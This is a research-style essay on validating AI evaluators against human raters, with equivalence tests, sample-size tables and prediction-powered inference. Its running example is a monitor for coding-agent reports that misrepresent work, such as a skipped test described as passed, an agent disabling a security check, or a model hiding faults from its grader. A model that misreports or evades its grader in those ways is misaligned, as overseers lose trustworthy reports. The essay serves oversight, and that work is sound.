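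Selecting items on which people disagree also makes an AI evaluator falsely appear better than human raters. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.43 higher than the human baseline for judging whether the content was adequate. He et al. then put a human rater in the evaluator's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. This rater also appeared far better than the other two, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. The other two were bound to agree poorly because the summaries were chosen for their disagreement.

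Over all the items, the best evaluators from the original studies scored below the fair human baseline on every criterion, although for two of them the difference could have been due to chance. The most obvious evidence that the evaluators were better than people is therefore missing. The results can't show whether an evaluator was right in some cases where the panel was wrong, because the panel's ratings were the only standard. Testing whether evaluators are better than people requires items with independently known answers, like the mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues used.

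### What carries over from imaging

Imaging scientists validate an observer for a stated task, and AI evaluators need to be validated the same way. When GPT-4 rated 400 commit messages, its agreement with human raters was 0.75 on how well the messages explained a change but only 0.41 on how well they described it. Calling GPT-4 a valid judge of commit messages would therefore be too broad. For an AI evaluator, the task definition must also state whether the standard is a fact, the view of a particular group of people, or a range of acceptable answers.

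**Measuring human variation.** Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The language model Mistral Large had an agreement of 0.28 with their median rating, while each student's agreement with the median of the other eight was 0.40. The model seemed to do better than a person only when its score was compared with the students' agreement with one another, which was 0.23. Comparing each student with the median of the others requires several ratings of every item, and He and colleagues found that at least four raters are needed, because the median of only two others removes little noise. Hillis and Schartz recommend the same minimum for readers in imaging.

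The conditions that matter for testing differ between the two fields. In imaging, they include small lesions and images from new software. For an AI evaluator used in training, they include the answers that score highest after the model has been optimized against the evaluator. In the example of the flattering phrase, checking 100 random answers had only a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, while checking five answers, each the highest-scoring of 1,000, would have a 99% chance. The experiments with o3 add another condition, the model's beliefs about its grader, which imaging never needed to vary.

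## What should be shown before an AI evaluator replaces human raters?

Developers often justify an AI evaluator with a single figure for its agreement with human raters on one sample of answers. That is weak evidence if the evaluator will be used to reward a model in training or decide which of two models is safer. Results from medical imaging and AI suggest eight requirements, which published AI studies meet unevenly.

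### Eight requirements

1. State the context of use: the question, the kind of output, the rating scale and the decision that depends on the scores. GPT-4 agreed with the raters of commit messages much better on one criterion than on another. AI studies name their own task but sometimes borrow evidence from a different one. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions about meetings, cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, and takes this as a sign that AI evaluators are reasonably reliable. It is more careful about the rating scale. In an earlier benchmark, GPT-4's ten-point scores separated only three levels of quality, so it uses three points.

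2. Use raters who represent the people the evaluator will replace. An evaluator can come to agree with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers who rated the same items. The study of German medical answers meets this requirement because physicians did the rating. Many others rely on a few graduate students, much as imaging studies rely on medical physicists in place of radiologists.

3. Fix the margin before seeing the data, as the FDA's MRI researchers did. Calderon and colleagues observe that many studies never explicitly measure how well their evaluator matches people, let alone test it against a margin. Medical researchers had similar trouble. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 reports on equivalence from the 1990s. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a difference was not significant, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set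 in advance.

4. Keep calibration data apart from test data. Yu and colleagues did this in their MRI study, and Gupta and colleagues did it when they tested Bloom. When labels are scarce, the separation often breaks down. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the agreement it reports is therefore agreement with another model, which the paper openly calls a real weakness.

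5. Test the comparison that the evaluator will decide. In the Mayo Clinic experiment, correlations above 0.98 hid a large error about iterative reconstruction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a similar point for AI. If an evaluator is right about 90% of each model's answers, its estimate of a model's average score can still be wrong by 10 points in either direction. The order of two models is then certain only if they differ by more than 20 points. Tang and Qu did check whether their evaluators changed the ranking of models, but developers typically report only overall agreement.

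6. Test the evaluator on new models and on answers optimized against it. Optimization finds errors that a random sample misses, as the example of the flattering phrase showed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, examine whether specially trained evaluators still work on newer models and unfamiliar questions. But in the validation studies described earlier, people did not label answers that a model had learned to produce for the evaluator's approval.

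7. Include the uncertainty from both raters and items. Confidence intervals from the 13 imaging laboratories of Ba and colleagues differed greatly, partly because the laboratories counted different sources of variation. The Alternative Annotator Test does not estimate how much new raters would change the result, and neither does AltRA-Test, which resamples items and labels but ignores who gave each label. This requirement is largely unmet.

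8. Repeat the validation after any change of model or prompt. One prompt worked moderately well with GPT-4-turbo but no better than chance with GPT-5.5. Garcia and colleagues ask for periodic rechecks but set no schedule.

### A validation plan with numbers

Suppose a company pays people to read transcripts of a coding agent and mark whether the agent's final report misrepresents what it did. The company wants to replace these raters with an AI evaluator. It decides in advance that it will do so only if the evaluator's rate of agreement with a human rater is no more than 5 percentage points below the rate between two human raters.

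For each transcript, one rater supplies a reference label. A second rater and the evaluator then label the transcript without seeing it. If both match the reference, or neither does, the transcript does not favour either of them. Only the *discordant* transcripts, where exactly one of them matches, affect the result. Let *b* be the number where only the evaluator matches, *c* the number where only the second rater does, *n* the total and Δ the margin. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, gives a simple test statistic from earlier work:

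$$Z=\frac{b-c+n\Delta}{\sqrt{b+c-n\Delta^2}}$$

The evaluator passes if *Z* is above 1.645, which limits the chance of passing an unacceptable evaluator to about 5%. If the evaluator is really as good as the second rater and a share *d* of transcripts is discordant, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

| Discordant transcripts | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
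|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 62 |
| 20% | 495 | 124 |
| 30% | 742 | 186 |

With 20% discordant, the company needs 495 transcripts. Suppose 99 turn out to be discordant. If the evaluator alone matches on 46 and the second rater alone on 53, *Z* is 1.80 and the evaluator passes. If the split is 45 to 54, *Z* is 1.59 and it fails. (A margin of 15 points would require only 55 transcripts, which helps explain why the Alternative Annotator Test can work with 50 to 100 items.)

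The simple statistic is unreliable in small studies. In Tango's simulations with 30 items, it produced false findings of equivalence up to 18.7% of the time instead of 5%. With his own version, the rate stayed close to or below 5%.

The company won't know in advance what share of transcripts will be discordant, meaning that only one of the evaluator and the second rater matches the reference. If each matches the reference 85% of the time and their mismatches are unrelated, the share is 25.5%, and the study needs about 630 transcripts. The company can also count the discordant transcripts partway through and adjust the number of transcripts in the study, without checking whether the evaluator or the second rater matches the reference more often. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* applies this idea to medical tests.

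The required number depends even more on the evaluator's true quality. It rises from 495 to about 1,370 if the evaluator is actually 2 points worse than the second rater, which the company would accept, and falls to about 250 if it is 2 points better. Planners of medical trials usually assume no difference, according to *Through the looking glass*, though they also need far fewer patients when the new treatment is slightly better.

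**More raters.** The calculation so far ignores differences between raters. Suppose the evaluator's shortfall varies from one set of raters to another, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Four independent comparisons, each with different raters, would add a standard error of 2 points, as much as the 495 transcripts contribute. No realistic number of transcripts could make up for that. Twelve comparisons would add only 1.2 points, and about 740 transcripts would then restore the 80% chance of passing.

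The company also wants to know whether each new version of the agent misleads less than the last. Suppose the evaluator and the raters disagree on 10% of transcripts from each version, with errors in both directions. People would have to label about 1,900 transcripts from each version to estimate how much the evaluator's bias differs between them to within 2 percentage points (with 95% confidence). If the agent misleads in about 30% of these tests, measuring the change with human labels alone would take about 4,000 transcripts from each version, so validating the evaluator for this comparison takes nearly half as many human labels as doing without it.

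**Rare, serious failures.** Agreement is a poor measure for a monitor that must catch something rare, such as an agent disabling a security check. The company should show that the monitor's miss rate is low. Catching all of 300 true cases shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, because a monitor that misses 1% of cases would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching them all. If the monitor misses one, the company would need about 470 cases to show the same thing. If the failure occurs in one transcript in 1,000, people would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to find 300 examples, so the company will probably have to create them.

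### Keeping some human labels

A developer can also let the evaluator label everything and have people correct its average error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat the evaluator's labels as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method with statistical guarantees. Let *f* be the evaluator's label and *Y* the human one. The evaluator labels *N* items, and both label a further *n*. The estimate of the average human label is

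$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

The first term is the evaluator's average on the large set. The second is the amount by which it overstates the human average, measured on the small one. The two sets are independent, so the uncertainties add up:

$$\hat\theta\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Suppose the evaluator flags 3,400 of 10,000 transcripts as misleading. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 132 and people flag 112. It flags 30 that people consider honest and misses 10 that they consider misleading, so it overstates the rate by 20/400, or 5 points. Subtracting this from the evaluator's original rate of 34% gives a corrected estimate of 29%.

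| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 34% | 33.1% to 34.9% |
| 400 human labels alone | 28% | 23.6% to 32.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 29% | 25.8% to 32.2% |

The evaluator alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. Combining the evaluator's scores with human labels gives an estimate as precise as one from about 760 human labels alone. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people judge single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query, and tests it on a live product.

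The correction is valid only if the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the same population. Suppose the next version of the agent misleads less often, and the evaluator flags 20% of its transcripts. Subtracting the old 5 points gives 15%. But the overstatement came from false alarms and misses, whose numbers change with the failure rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share *p* depends on the true rate θ, the share of misleading reports caught *q*₁ and the share of honest reports passed *q*₀:

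$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

In the sample of 400, *q*₁ is 102/112 and *q*₀ is 258/288. Solving for θ gives 12%, not 15%. This is correct if the evaluator recognizes both kinds of report from the new version as well as it did in the sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected estimate can stay unbiased when the population changes, under an assumption about the evaluator described there as realistic. But a new version may also mislead in ways that are harder to recognize, so a fresh sample of human labels is safer.

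### How many labels an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt asked how much any such method could save. They considered yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct, and assumed that the developer knows the true score for a random sample. With unlimited evaluator labels, the best unbiased method makes each true label worth at most

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the true ones. They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the evaluator is right about the model's answers no more often than the model is right on its task. At best, 500 true labels then do the work of 1,000.

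The limit arises because the evaluator makes at least as many mistakes as the model it judges. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the evaluator misjudges 100, the correction is about as noisy as the failure count it is supposed to improve. The saving also depends on which mistakes the evaluator makes:

| The evaluator's 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers | Value of each true label (τ) | True labels needed instead of 1,000 |
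|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 1.80 | 556 |
| Half false alarms, half misses | 1.25 | 802 |
| All misses (it approves every answer) | 1.00 | 1,000 |

All three evaluators are right 90% of the time, but the last one saves no human labels. A high agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that an evaluator will reduce the need for them.

Real savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated τ for leading 2024 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. It stayed below two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbot answers. Using the evaluator's degree of confidence instead of a yes-or-no judgment helped a little.

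The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the evaluator makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical maximum savings rise from a factor of two to a factor of ten. In the transcript example, the evaluator was wrong on 10% of transcripts and the agent misled in about 28%, so savings above a factor of two were possible. The limit matters most for a new model that is better than every available evaluator.

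### The objection from cost

Developers adopt AI evaluators because human ratings are expensive, so they may object that this standard defeats the purpose. The plan with 740 transcripts needs two human labels for each. At five minutes per label, that is about 123 hours of work, which would cost $3,700 at $30 an hour, or about $62,000 at $500 an hour, the top rate that Unell and colleagues cite for expert oncologists. Access to raters can also be a problem. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts judged AI answers to management problems, warns that extending such a benchmark to newer models becomes infeasible as its organizers lose access to the original experts.

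The effort put into validation can depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, as the FDA recommends for simulations. A developer choosing between early prompts may need only a 10-point margin and 124 items. The larger study is justified for an evaluator that will supply the reward for a major training run or be used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Human labels also remain useful after the evaluator changes. If the company stores the transcripts and their labels, it can test each new version of the evaluator on them without paying for the same labels again. It should keep some of them from the people who write the evaluator's prompts, because repeated tuning on the same labels would turn them from test data into calibration data. New versions of the agent need some new labels, and the company can use prediction-powered inference to get more from a small sample.

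Dorner and colleagues' result weakens the objection in the case where developers most want to avoid human labels. If an evaluator can at best halve the number of labels needed to measure a new model accurately, a developer who uses none accepts an unknown error.

### The objection that raters are wrong too

Human raters get tired, disagree and fall for persuasive falsehoods, but if their mistakes are mostly unrelated, a more accurate evaluator can still do better on a test of agreement with them. Omar and colleagues checked this with AltRA-Test on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with known labels, which people label correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

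Photographs of cats and lorries are an easy case, because people rarely share a mistaken belief about them. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by people and the evaluator limit every test that relies on human labels. A developer who suspects such errors can ask specialists to review the disagreements without knowing which label came from the evaluator. In the plan with 495 transcripts, the specialists could start with the 99 discordant ones, which is a manageable number. They should also review a random sample of cases where everyone agreed, because any shared errors would be among those cases.

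The objection is therefore a reason to find better raters, not to skip validation. The limit on savings applies to any cheap substitute for correct labels, including labels from crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers' majority view is right less often than the model being evaluated, their labels have the same limited value as a weak AI evaluator's.

### The objection that raters can't check very capable systems

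A more serious problem arises when a model's work is too hard for its raters to judge reliably. Suppose the reference answers to 100 yes-or-no questions come from people who get 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A matches the reference answers on 95 questions and B on only 85, so the better model scores lower. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when the models correctly answer every question the reference gets right. An evaluator validated by agreement with these people would repeat their mistake.

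Developers can instead validate the evaluator on cases where the answer is known without relying on raters. Some tasks have answers that can be checked, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that hidden tests can verify. In other cases, the developer can insert an error, as imaging scientists insert a lesion, and so knows the answer even when no rater can detect it.

For the coding agent, planting faults could work as follows:

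1. Collect transcripts that are known to be sound, because hidden tests confirm that the code works and the logs confirm the agent's report.
2. Copy each transcript and introduce one fault, such as a skipped test that the report describes as passed.
3. Give the evaluator both versions separately and in random order. The share of pairs in which it gives the faulty version the worse score is its AUC, just as in a forced choice.
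4. Make the faults gradually harder to notice, and have people judge some of the same transcripts. This shows where raters begin to fail and whether the evaluator still succeeds beyond that point.
5. Keep some kinds of fault out of development entirely and use them only in the final test.

The method can supply the 300 true cases needed to set an upper limit on the miss rate, but that limit applies only to the mixture of faults tested. If the 300 cases consist of ten kinds of fault with 30 examples each, an evaluator that catches them all could still miss up to 9.5% of any one kind.

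Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, as the calcium specks in the FDA's simulated breast trial may have been. A lie inserted into a transcript may clash with the rest of it, while a capable model that lied would keep its whole account consistent. The developer should compare how well the evaluator detects planted faults with how well it detects the real cases people have found.

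A test of an AI evaluator can also depend on a second evaluator, which is easy to overlook. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests whether evaluators' complaints point to passages already marked as faulty. A small language model decides whether each complaint refers to the marked passage, and no person audited those decisions. The paper advises readers to give more weight to results that don't depend on this step. Asking the evaluator for a simple score or a choice between two versions removes the need for a second model.

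Testing whether a model would hide a fault from its grader requires more than editing a transcript. Developers can train a model to misbehave in a known way, as Redwood Research did, and vary the information it is given about who is grading it and what they reward. The results still cover only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to create, so the developer should name those kinds in the context of use and keep people looking for others.
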